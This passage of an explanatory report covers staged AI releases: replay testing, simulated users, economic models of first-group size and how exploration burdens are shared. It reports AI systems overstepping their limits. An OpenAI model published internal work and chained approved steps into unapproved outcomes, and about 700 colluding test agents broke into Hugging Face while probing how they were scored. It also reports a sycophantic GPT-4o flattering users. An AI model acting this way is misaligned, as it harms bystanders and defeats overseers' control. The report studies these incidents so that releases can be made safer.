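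Private data has the same problem when a new model can do something its predecessor could not. People ask for what they think a model can do, so last month's conversations contain few requests that only the new model could handle. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that replay would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Replay is therefore most accurate for small updates, which also need staged release least.

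### Simulated users and tools

If there are no suitable conversations to replay, another AI model can write the user's side. In the forecasting experiment, the team had a model write 100,000 requests for each dangerous substance. They also had a model write 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the assistants multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being switched off. A developer can produce any number of such users cheaply and without harming anyone.

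But a language model writes the simulated users' messages, so their questions reflect its predictions of what people would ask. A forecast based on 1,000 simulated users may accurately predict the behaviour of 90,000 more and still be wrong about real people. Williams and colleagues briefly tried continuing replayed conversations for several turns, and found that this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That result concerns how often the model misbehaves, not how a real person changes over weeks of use. Simulated users also cannot lose sleep, savings or family.

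Simulating a computer system has worked better. AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, may take hundreds of steps that depend on files and websites. Letting an untested agent act on real ones could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

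Williams and colleagues measured realism by giving another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. At first, the model mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. When the simulator could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the simulator had a real session to imitate, and they note that this helps less when the new model acts very differently from the one in that session.

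### Employees as first users

Employees can test a model on real work before customers have it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such test, of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside OpenAI, it did things that the company's existing tests had not revealed.

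Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes acted outside the limits OpenAI had set. In one case it published work that it had been told to share only inside the company. In other cases, each step looked acceptable by itself, but the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI had designed its tests for shorter tasks, and its controls mostly judged one action at a time.

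OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the model, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Then it replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

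Here the staged release worked as intended, before any customer was exposed. Like Anthropic's experience with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, it also supports the claim that tests alone are not enough. The evidence that the new safeguards fixed the problem is weaker than the evidence that the problem existed. OpenAI tried the safeguards on situations like those that had inspired them, so the replay shows that they catch familiar failures better than before. Several quiet weeks among a limited group cannot rule out rare new failures.

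Some of the effects also reached people outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the work that the model had published, but other people had already seen it and benefited from using it in their own work. Formal tests can also affect outsiders, with worse results. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Moving exploration inside the company reduces the risk to outsiders only if the developer isolates and monitors the model.

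Employees are a good substitute for customers who will use a model for similar work. They use it all day on varied tasks, they know how to report a fault, and the developer can see what happened. But they are a poor substitute for lonely teenagers or people in the early stages of psychosis, since a software company employs few minors and presumably few people who rely on its chatbot as their main companion. The developer also has to take employees' warnings seriously, as OpenAI learned when it released the GPT-4o update even though some of its testers had doubts.

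### Which harms testing can take off users

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, assuming that a developer carries out each method competently and acts on the results.

| Harm | Red-teaming | Forecasting | Replay | Employees | First users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen misuse by attackers | Good | Good until attackers adapt | Partial | Poor | Poor if vetted |
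| Bad answers in everyday chats | Partial | Only for named faults | Good for common faults | Partial | Good if they report |
| Overstepping during long tasks | Partial | Untested | Partial, with simulated tools | Good | Good |
| Blocking of harmless requests | Poor | Poor | Good | Partial | Good |
| Slow harm to a user's health or relationships | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Only with long follow-up |
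| Harm to people with a rare vulnerability | Only if testers think of it | Poor | Partial | Poor | Only in large groups |
| Harm to bystanders | Only if testers think of it | Only for named faults | Partial | Poor | Poor |

Testing could spare users most of the harms in the first four rows. Before release, red-teamers can look for misuse, a replay can measure common bad answers, and employees can check whether an agent follows its instructions. A developer could also run a new filter over old conversations to estimate how many harmless requests it will block. Since developers have these other ways to find such faults, one that leaves them for customers to find does so to save money or time.

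Tests of a model's answers can cover part of the fifth row. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 before release showed that its underlying model had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the model's instructions in Anthropic's app, and that it is working on the problem in training. Early users of the app were better protected as a result. But the tests rated only what the model wrote. To learn whether people who talk to it every night are better or worse off after six months, a developer has to follow those people over that time.

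Harms to bystanders are harder to find, because a live release is also a poor way to learn about them. For foreseeable harms such as fake sexual images, red-teaming would work better than waiting, since a tester can ask the model for one. For unforeseen harms, no method in the table is reliable. A developer that defends a live stage as the only way to discover such harms would also have to look for them outside its product, for example by asking banks about fraud or schools about harassment.

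## How large should the first group be, and will a developer choose well?

A larger first group teaches a developer more but exposes more people to harm. Past some size, one more user adds more expected harm than the extra learning is worth. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) works out that size in an economic model and finds that a developer left to itself tends to exceed it.

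### How the model works

The model has one developer, a population of identical households and two periods. In the first period, the developer decides how many people may buy its AI product. In the second, it uses what it has learned to decide whether to sell to everyone or withdraw the product. The product is useful to its buyers, but it may also harm them, for instance by manipulating them, and may harm other people, such as by making fraud easier. Nobody knows beforehand how bad either harm is, and the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society.

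Let k be the smallest number of users that guarantees useful information. A smaller first group of m users yields it with probability (m/k)^a, where a lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly returns diminish. Suppose k is one million and a is 0.5. A first group of 10,000 then has a 10% chance of yielding useful information, and a group of 250,000 has a 50% chance. The first 10,000 users add ten percentage points, while going from 240,000 to 250,000 adds only about one.

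### The best size

Information has value only if it could change a decision. Suppose ten million people might use a product that is worth $30 to each of them, but the expected harm per user is $80, counting harm to the user and to others. On those figures, nobody should release it. But there is a 10% chance that the true harm is only $10 per user. If a first stage revealed this, a full release would be worth $20 per user, or $200 million in all. The value of information, V, is a 10% chance of that gain, or $20 million. The net cost to society of each first user, c, is $80 − $30 = $50.

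The expected gain from a first stage of m users is:

V × (m/k)^a − c × m

The best group is the one where the last user adds as much in expected information as in expected harm. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

m = k × (aV / ck)^(1/(1 − a))

Here aV/ck is 0.2 and the exponent is 2, so the best first group is 0.04 × one million, or 40,000 people. They have a 20% chance of producing the information, which gives it an expected value of $4 million, and the expected harm is $2 million. A group of 250,000 would be worse than no release, because the expected harm would be $12.5 million and the expected value of the information only $10 million. Apart from a discount for the future, this is the formula Guerreiro and colleagues derive.

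The best group size is very sensitive to c. It shrinks to 10,000 if c is $100 and grows to 160,000 if c is $25. Making the group too large also loses more than making it too small. If c is actually $50, a group of 10,000 still achieves three-quarters of the maximum net gain, while a group of 160,000 achieves none of it. A developer that is unsure of the harm should therefore start with a group that is probably too small.

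That advice depends on the shape of the learning curve, because a small first stage makes sense only for harms that a small group can reveal. When a is below 1, the first users reveal so much that some test is always worthwhile. But for a rare harm, the chance of receiving a report rises almost in proportion to the number of users until that chance is fairly large, which corresponds to a = 1. Each user then provides information worth V/k = $20 but costs $50, so the best size for the first group is zero.

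### Why the developer admits too many people

In the basic model, buyers pay less for a product that they expect to harm them, so the developer takes that harm into account through the price. It takes much less account of harm to others, because it suffers at most the same share as any single household. Its optimism lowers its estimate of the harm further. Guerreiro and colleagues find three consequences:

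- When both the developer and society would want a test, the developer tests on more people.
- At some levels of expected harm, the developer skips the test and releases to everyone when society would want a test.
- After some disappointing results, the developer launches when it ought to withdraw.

Modest errors can have large effects because c is the difference between harm and benefit. If the developer in the example counts only $55 of the $80 in harm per user, its net cost per user is $25 and it will admit 160,000 people, which eliminates society's gain from the test. If it counts $40, it will admit a million. If it counts less than $30, it will release to all ten million immediately. These figures hold V constant, but in the full model an optimistic developer also overestimates V, which leads it to admit even more people.

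In this model, a developer that bears none of the harm its product does to others never tests, provided people will buy the product. Real developers do limit their releases. The paper cites Project Glasswing, although that programme was mainly meant to give defenders a head start. Fear of lawsuits or a damaged reputation may make real developers more careful than the one in the model.

### Taxes and permits

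Economists usually propose taxing harm to others. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs is enough if the developer and society agree about the risks. The tax fails when the developer is more optimistic than society, because the developer expects to pay little. If it expects $55 of harm per user, it will admit 160,000 people even though it knows it must pay for any harm.

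The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own forecast of the harm. But an optimistic developer also overestimates the chance that the test will go well and lead to a profitable launch, so it would still test on too many people. To correct for this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, which it cannot observe, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic. If every developer pays the same tax per user, some will choose too many first users and others too few.

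Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage permit. The regulator first decides whether the expected harm is low enough for immediate release. If not, it caps the first group at the size that is best for society. After the test, it either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and so will fill the cap. The permit also works when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes. In that case, a tax on actual harm fails even if everyone agrees about the risks.

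This result depends on some generous assumptions. The model measures welfare by the regulator's own beliefs, so the regulator is never wrong about the expected harm or how quickly users reveal it. A real regulator could easily set the cap several times too high or too low. The model also assumes that test results are public. Developers now choose what to publish, so a real permit would need disclosure rules. Finally, the model has only one developer, so no competitor can launch while the first group is still testing.

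### When users misjudge harm to themselves

Suppose $12 of the $80 falls on the user. A user who knows this will pay at most $18 for a product otherwise worth $30, which gives the developer a reason to reduce the harm, but a user who ignores it will pay the full $30. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when users ignore the harm, the gap between the developer's choice and society's widens, because the developer neither suffers the harm nor loses revenue from it. As a possible example, they cite experiments suggesting that people who rely on language models may remember less and think less independently.

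The sycophantic version of GPT-4o fits this pattern, because trial users liked it and came back more often. The two-stage permit still works in theory if the regulator counts these harms, but satisfied buyers will not report them.

### Learning from time or from use

Other economists disagree about whether society should slow the adoption of AI or speed it up. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour slow adoption. In their model, a new technology can spread through every sector of the economy, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that had adopted it would then be unable to give it up. As years pass without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none will come, at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology.

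Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate their model with a 20% chance that a disaster lies ahead, at an average distance of 20 years, and with half of the adopting sectors unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one lies ahead falls to about 8%. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. In the model, faster growth calls for more caution because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because it makes the loss from a short delay smaller relative to the gains still to come. The values are illustrative, so the 40 years is not a forecast for AI.

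Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that if a product is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of people who use it, so nobody learns anything without adoption. Suppose that in each of two periods, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if the product is harmful, damage of 4. If society could learn nothing from adoption, it should adopt the product only if the chance of harm is below 25%.

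Now suppose the chance of harm is 35% and society can withdraw the product after the first period. Full adoption has an expected loss of 0.4 in the first period but is certain to reveal any harm. The 65% chance that the product is safe and society keeps it adds 0.585 if the second period counts for 0.9 of the first, so the total expected gain is about 0.19. Adoption by half the population would bring an expected loss of about 0.09, because it exposes millions of people and misses the harm half the time. In this model, the best first stage for a reversible release therefore includes either everyone or nobody.

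If release is irreversible, the first users remain exposed even after the harm becomes known, and a partial stage can be best. The table applies the payoffs in Gans's model to this example. (Some of the solved formulas in the January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips, so the figures come from the payoffs directly.)

| Chance that the product is harmful | Best first stage if reversible | Best first stage if irreversible |
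|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everyone | 69% of people |
| 26% | Everyone | 47% of people |
| 35% | Everyone | Nobody |
| 45% | Nobody | Nobody |

In the same example, the best size for the first group depends heavily on the source of learning. Suppose that any harm has a 50% chance of coming to light in the first period, regardless of how many people use the product. If the chance of harm is 35%, nobody should adopt in the first period, even if release is reversible. If no harm has appeared by the second period, the chance of harm falls to 21% and everyone should adopt. So Gans can be right under his assumptions, and Acemoglu and Lensman under theirs. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption might speed up learning, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

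Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the harm. Red-teaming and replays of old conversations let a developer learn about foreseeable misuse and common bad answers without releasing anything, so delay is useful for those harms. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that Gans considers hard to assess without real use. Harms that develop slowly take both real use and time to assess.

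Gans's practical advice is also more cautious than the reversible case suggests. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper-style essay, Gans (2024) expects the unintended consequences of AI to be hard to reverse and recommends small experiments to find harms while there is still time to limit the damage.

### Limits that change with the evidence

Both of those models assume everyone sees the same evidence. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) instead models a firm that knows more than the regulator, cares less about the risks, and cannot undo a release. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how much risk it will accept, so it looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

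The worst case is a firm that becomes slightly more confident as time passes without a disaster. Suppose the firm will expand whenever it puts the chance of serious harm below 10%, while society would want it below 2%. A few quiet months lower the firm's estimate from 12% to 8%, so it admits more users. After more quiet months the estimate falls to 6% and the firm expands again, though society would still want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism and offer it as a reply to Sam Altman's defence of iterative deployment. They argue that "a little learning is dangerous" when nothing limits how far the firm may expand. If the possible damage grows fast enough compared with the possible benefit, the loss has no upper bound.

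Their solution is a limit on the scale of release, which the regulator raises or lowers as its own evidence changes. Below the limit, the firm pays no extra tax and may stop at any time. If a firm that is more willing to take risks decides to stop, a cautious regulator with the same information would want to stop too. The regulator should not subsidise expansion below the limit, because that would make the firm slower to respond to bad news.

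The drawback is that the limit also holds back a firm with excellent private evidence that its product is safe, because the regulator can't tell it apart from a firm that is only slightly more optimistic. If outsiders could check the firm's evidence, the regulator could raise the limit sooner.

### Releases that are hard to undo

Published weights are the clearest example of an irreversible release, and Koh and Sanguanmoo cite them as one. The size of the first group hardly matters if any member can copy the model for everyone else, so a developer that wants to learn from a small group should host the model before publishing its weights.

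Guerreiro and colleagues model irreversible release by removing the second period from the calculation. A test then has no value, so the regulator should permit products whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the rest. This is too simple for a product that reaches users in stages, because a first stage can still protect people who have not yet joined, even if it cannot help those who have (irreversible column of the table).

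A hosted model can also be hard to withdraw in practice. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after the harm to learning became clear. The total harm also depends on how quickly the developer responds. If a fault injures 100 people a week, correcting it in half a week allows about 50 injuries, while taking 20 weeks allows about 2,000. OpenAI's response times for the GPT-4o update and for the slower harm among ChatGPT users differed by roughly that much.

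Slow correction is a reason to start with fewer people. In the earlier example, c should include everything that happens to a first user until the developer acts. If the developer takes twice as long to act and c doubles to $100, the best first group falls from 40,000 to 10,000. A developer can therefore justify a larger first group by showing that it can detect a fault and withdraw the product quickly.

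### Giving defenders the model first

Giving defenders a head start is a separate reason to keep the first stage narrow. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long that head start should last, using a game in which a laboratory decides how long defenders have a new AI model while attackers have only the previous one.

Defenders have more to do than attackers. They must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for people to install it, which the paper assumes takes nine weeks. Attackers only need to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model.

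Under the paper's estimates, a defender with Claude Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks on average to ship a fix for a flaw, and an attacker with the same model needs about seven weeks to be ready to attack. An attacker with only the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs about twelve, so early access puts the defender ahead. If both sides always have the same model, attacks become about a quarter more frequent as that model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and defenders end up little better off.

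When there are two flaws, the laboratory's best choice for Mythos Preview is to give defenders 24 weeks of early access, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. Early access for defenders was also the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulations for each of four successive model upgrades.

The general result is more convincing than the 168 days. Landolt and colleagues got the success rates by asking a panel of five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, to estimate them from test results, and they had to assume the cost of delay. With one flaw instead of two, the best period for Mythos Preview falls to 12 weeks, and real software has far more than two flaws.

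Landolt and colleagues warn that the laboratory in this model may also end the head start sooner than society would want, because it weighs its own cost of delay against the benefit to defenders. The model has only one laboratory. Competition could make the problem worse, because defenders would lose their advantage as soon as another company released an equally capable AI model to everyone.

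## Who carries the burden, and can it be shared fairly?

After deciding how many people to admit first, a developer still has to choose which people. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats exploration as a burden that future users impose on the present one. The present user would always prefer the option that looks best now, and only later users gain if the system tries something else.

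The usual measure of this burden is regret. For each user, we take the expected result of the best available option and subtract the expected result of the option the user got. Adding up these differences gives the total regret.

In the clinic described earlier, the old remedy cures six patients in ten and the new one cures either everybody or nobody. If the clinic tries the new remedy on the first of its ten patients, the expected regret is 0.3 cures, because half the time the remedy fails and that patient loses a 60% chance of a cure. If the clinic never tries it, the expected regret is 2 cures, because half the time all ten patients get a 60% chance of a cure instead of a guaranteed one. Testing makes the total expected regret much smaller, but the first patient bears all of what remains.

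### The two bridges

Raghavan and colleagues show that exploration can also burden a whole group. In their example, an app recommends routes over two bridges without knowing which is quicker. Of every 10,000 drivers, 9,500 belong to a majority that can reach only the top bridge. The other 500 are a minority, of whom 475 can reach only the bottom bridge and 25 can reach either.

The app follows a common rule and chooses whichever option could still turn out best given the evidence so far. This rule favours options with little data. With everybody on the road, the app has 20 times as much data about the top bridge, so it will probably send the 25 drivers over the bottom one. If only the minority used the app, most of its data would be about the bottom bridge, and it would probably send the 25 over the top one.

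The majority's presence therefore makes the minority worse off if the top bridge is quicker, and better off if the bottom bridge is. Nobody's interests conflict, since the quicker bridge is quicker for everyone who can reach it, so the harm comes only from how the app learns.

Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of these two outcomes, or even come close. With T drivers and bridges that differ by only 1/√T, no algorithm can tell the two cases apart in time. The minority's regret can then grow in proportion to √T, whereas under the better outcome it would have stayed below a fixed limit.

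Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example somewhat pathological because it depends on fixing the number of drivers in advance. If drivers keep arriving indefinitely, the majority's presence eventually stops harming the minority. The loss to each driver is also tiny. But a first stage lasts only weeks, so an early user can't rely on the harm disappearing in time. The example still shows that extra data from other people can leave a group worse off.

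### Learning without giving anyone a worse option

Deliberate exploration may be unnecessary if users are varied enough. A "greedy" system never explores on purpose and gives each user whatever looks best for that user. This would fail in the clinic, where the old remedy looks best for every patient and so nobody tries the new one. But if patients differ, the new remedy may look best for some of them, and the clinic can learn about it by treating them, without giving anyone an option that looks worse.

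Raghavan and colleagues prove that if users' circumstances include a little random variation, a greedy system does almost as well as any other. The harm that a majority can do to a minority also nearly disappears.

Some staged releases already resemble this. A firm with a lot of old software to check had good reason to expect a benefit from Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could learn from the firm's experience without asking it to accept an expected loss. However, the proof assumes that the same formula links every user's circumstances to the expected result, so that lessons from one user apply to the rest. A programmer's good month with a model is very little evidence of how it would affect someone in the early stages of psychosis.

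### Free riders

People who can wait usually do better than people who go first. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) compares someone who learns alone with a free rider who watches others. The lone learner's regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds because, to do well, they must occasionally check options that look worse. The free rider's regret stays below a fixed limit. Between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, the lone learner's unavoidable regret roughly doubles, while the free rider's hardly changes.

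If everybody has the same tastes, the free rider can just watch which options a competent learner keeps choosing, without seeing anyone's results. This shortcut is risky with AI models because it works only if the people being watched can tell good results from bad. In OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o, users came back more often to the version that flattered them.

When people differ, a free rider can learn from others' exploration only if they know those people's results and characteristics and resemble some mixture of them. A hospital that waits six months before adopting a model will learn little if the early users were all software firms, or if the developer didn't share their results.

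A staged release is meant to spare later users the harms that early users suffer, so some free riding is intended. This free riding is harder to defend if the same people go first every time. A developer could rotate the burden by choosing different early users for each new model.

### Bargaining over who explores

Baek and Farias study how to divide exploration between groups. They find that the plan with the least total regret can be extremely unfair, because it assigns exploration to whichever group loses least from it. That may be the group whose existing options are worst.

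Suppose 1,000 people must try a health chatbot before its developer can tell that it is worse than the care people already have. Someone with a poor local clinic loses $10 worth of health by relying on the chatbot, and someone with a good doctor loses $30. If each group had to run its own 1,000 trials, the first would lose $10,000 and the second $30,000. If they shared the results, 1,000 trials would be enough for both groups.

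| Trials by people with poor care / good care | Harm to people with poor care | Harm to people with good care | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 750 / 250 | $7,500 | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| 500 / 500 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |

The first split does the least total harm. But people with poor care lose as much as they would have lost alone, while people with good doctors learn the answer without losing anything.

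Baek and Farias instead use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains. Each group's gain is the harm it avoids compared with exploring alone. If people with poor care do x of the trials, the gains are $10 × (1,000 − x) and $30 × x, and their product is largest when x is 500. Each group then suffers half the harm it would have suffered alone.

This solution doesn't depend on the units in which we measure each group's harm. If the harm to people with poor care is really $20 rather than $10, the best split is still 500 each. This is an advantage because money values for harm often depend on income, which lowers the value placed on injuries to poorer people.

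The bargained split doubles the total harm in this example. Baek and Farias found a much smaller increase when they used real patient data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients. Balancing the gains across racial and age groups raised total regret only slightly.

Payment could avoid the extra harm. If the people with good doctors paid the others $15,000 to do all the trials, each group would be $15,000 better off than if it had learned alone. But poorer people would then be taking health risks for money, which cannot make up for every injury.

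*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) applies three ethical principles to systems that experiment on their users automatically: respect for persons, which protects users' autonomy; beneficence, which minimises risk to them; and justice, which distributes that risk fairly. In the chatbot example, beneficence favours the first split and justice favours one of the others. Bird and colleagues considered these questions urgent because such systems were reaching transport and healthcare, which large populations depend on. They also warned that some common safeguards may not work well for these systems.

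### Who goes first in practice

AI developers divide the risks and benefits when they choose their first users, even though they don't use a bargaining formula. The entries in this table are judgements about typical members of each group.

| First group | Early benefit | Ability to absorb a failure | Whose harm may go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | Time to repair flaws before attackers have the model | High, with security staff and backups | Small firms and individuals |
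| Developers | A lead in building products | Moderate, and their customers share the damage | Those customers, who may not know which model they are using |
| Paying subscribers | New features | Good for lost time, poor for lost data or money | People who cannot afford the subscription |
| Employees | Better tools and some influence over the product | High, with close monitoring | People whose lives and work are very different |
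| Free users | A newer model at no charge | Often low | People who give up without complaining |
| Minors | Help with schoolwork, or company | Lowest | Minors whom the developer takes for adults |

Going first is often a privilege. The first firms in Project Glasswing received a powerful security tool and usage credits, and the first users of Claude for Chrome could all afford a premium subscription. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) warns that large AI models may further advantage people who benefit from existing power structures, while historically marginalised communities bear most of the harm. A preview for well-resourced customers can contribute to this because it helps developers find and fix the faults that matter to those customers.

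People missing from the first group face their own risks later. If a preview includes no teenagers, the first teenagers to use the model are the first people exposed to any harms it poses to teenagers. They may arrive in the third month, after the developer has declared the preview a success, and they will probably get less warning and attention than the preview's members did. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) describes the same danger in general terms: the data may not represent the people a system later serves, and a good average can hide poor results for particular groups.

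A developer can leave vulnerable people out of early stages, which protects them only until the general release, or include a few with extra support and long follow-up. Either policy requires the developer to know who is vulnerable. *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) points out that online experimenters may not know whether users are old enough to consent or are especially vulnerable. An ordinary A/B test on free users could therefore include minors without the developer realising it.

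Sometimes a developer can direct the risk towards people with a weaker claim to protection. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which tested responses to abuse on a social network, included only accounts that software classified as abusive with high confidence. This reduced the chance of punishing innocent users. But the approach works only when the experimenter already knows what kind of harm to expect, and developers of a new AI model often don't.

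### A neutral board

A developer's choice of first users also reflects its own interests. It may prefer customers who spend heavily or are unlikely to embarrass it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose early-access participants instead of the developer. The board could reserve places for schools, small charities and people who use the model in less common languages.

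A board overseeing early access would still have to decide how widely to grant it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a range of policies for giving security developers early access. The most open admits all of them to a public beta. A narrower one selects those able to build and scale products for specific defensive needs, and the narrowest admits only those serving the highest-priority sectors. The board would choose the first policy if it wanted to learn about everyday faults, and the last if it was worried about attackers.

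The board would also need rules for deciding whom to trust. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) found that developers' safety policies lacked such rules. OpenAI's policy at the time, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define who qualified as trusted. There was little evidence about how much risk each kind of access adds for each audience. The board would start with the same lack of evidence, though it could require developers to collect and publish more.

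The proposal dates from 2021, but developers still chose their own partners for the 2026 previews of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6, in OpenAI's case with the US government involved. A board would need the power to refuse a developer's preferred list, and funding that did not come from that developer alone. It would also have to work quickly, because a preview may last only a few weeks. Recruiting standing panels of volunteers before any particular model is ready would help it do so.

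### The break-in at Hugging Face

Better selection of early users does not help bystanders, who never join and get no early benefit. Under Baek and Farias's definition, a division of exploration is unfair if any group gains nothing from it. Bystanders who would otherwise have been unaffected can only lose, so sharing the exploration more evenly among users cannot make that loss fair.

A test that involves no customers can also harm bystanders. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never intended to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and left some safeguards off, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

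*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI at first said that the agents were seeking the test's answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. METR's counts are approximate because it depended on records that OpenAI supplied and used often unreliable AI agents to read most of them. The harm is not in doubt, because Hugging Face had already reported it independently.

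The agents had gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff worked around the clock to remove the intruder, rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. The company hired outside investigators and reported the break-in to the police. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which passed some of the work to people even further from OpenAI's test. The agents had also used four accounts on four other online services.

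Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Record reported that OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source on 21 July. An outsider with weaker security might never have noticed the intrusion, and even if it had, it would have had no obvious reason to complain to OpenAI.

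When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company had to run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cybersecurity, so the company got the benefit meant for defenders only after the damage was done.

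As in Anthropic's security tests, exploring inside the company had moved the risk from willing users to strangers.

### When nobody can ask the bystanders

Some people think it is too much to demand consent for such tests. In *Experiments and Consent*, the blogger jefftk (2019) answers a critic of Uber's self-driving car trials on public roads by pointing out that medicine and academia rely on informed consent but most other fields do not. A post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015) goes further, arguing that an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing an untested change on everyone.

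A small first stage puts fewer bystanders at risk than an immediate full release, which is a good argument for starting small. The argument is weaker if the developer could have learned the same thing more safely or kept the old model for longer.

The programme committee of a 2015 computer-networking conference proposed a stricter rule in a statement attached to *Encore* (2014), a paper on measuring web censorship. Under this rule, researchers should not expose users to "an appreciable risk of substantial harm" without informed consent. A developer cannot get consent from everyone an escaped agent might reach, so if it extended the rule to bystanders, it would have to make the risk to them very small before starting a test. It would need to cut off outside connections and watch the agents closely enough to stop them at once. OpenAI believed that its environment was isolated, so it might have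 thought it was already following such a rule. An independent party would therefore also need to check the isolation.

### Where bandit models fail

The bandit models used by Raghavan, Jung, Baek and their colleagues assume that the system observes a result after every choice. In the Hugging Face case, the test was designed to score whether agents completed their tasks, and the score left out what another company would have to rebuild. Observed results also leave out harms that develop over months, because the system has made thousands of other choices by the time those harms appear.

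The models also limit how bad one choice can be. Jung and colleagues restrict each reward to between −1 and 1, so a single mistake can lose at most 2, and many small later gains can outweigh it. The harm from a death or a stolen database has no such natural limit. If one early failure could do more damage than all later users would gain, a low average regret is not a reason to proceed.

The models express every outcome as a number on one scale. The Nash solution doesn't require comparing units across groups, but someone still has to decide how many lost afternoons equal one mental health crisis within each group. Baek and Farias also assume that the system knows each person's group, but a chatbot's developer may not know that a user is 14.

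These models are therefore more useful for dividing small, frequent losses, such as wasted time and wrong answers, than for deciding who should face a risk of serious injury. For that risk, a developer can at least record how many people from each group it exposed, how long it followed them, and where it looked for harm to outsiders. If it followed 5,000 programmers and ten teenagers and found no injuries, it could use the rule of three to exclude injury rates above about one in 1,700 for the programmers, but it could not exclude even a rate of one in four for the teenagers.

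## What would the ethics of medical trials ask of a model release?

Doctors have been deciding for much longer than AI developers when a few people may face an unknown risk for others' benefit, and many of their rules are responses to abuse. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor black men and withheld effective treatment so the study could continue. In 1974 the United States created a commission to set out principles for research on people. Its *Belmont Report* (1979) names respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In practice, these principles require informed consent, an assessment of risks and benefits, and fair selection of participants.

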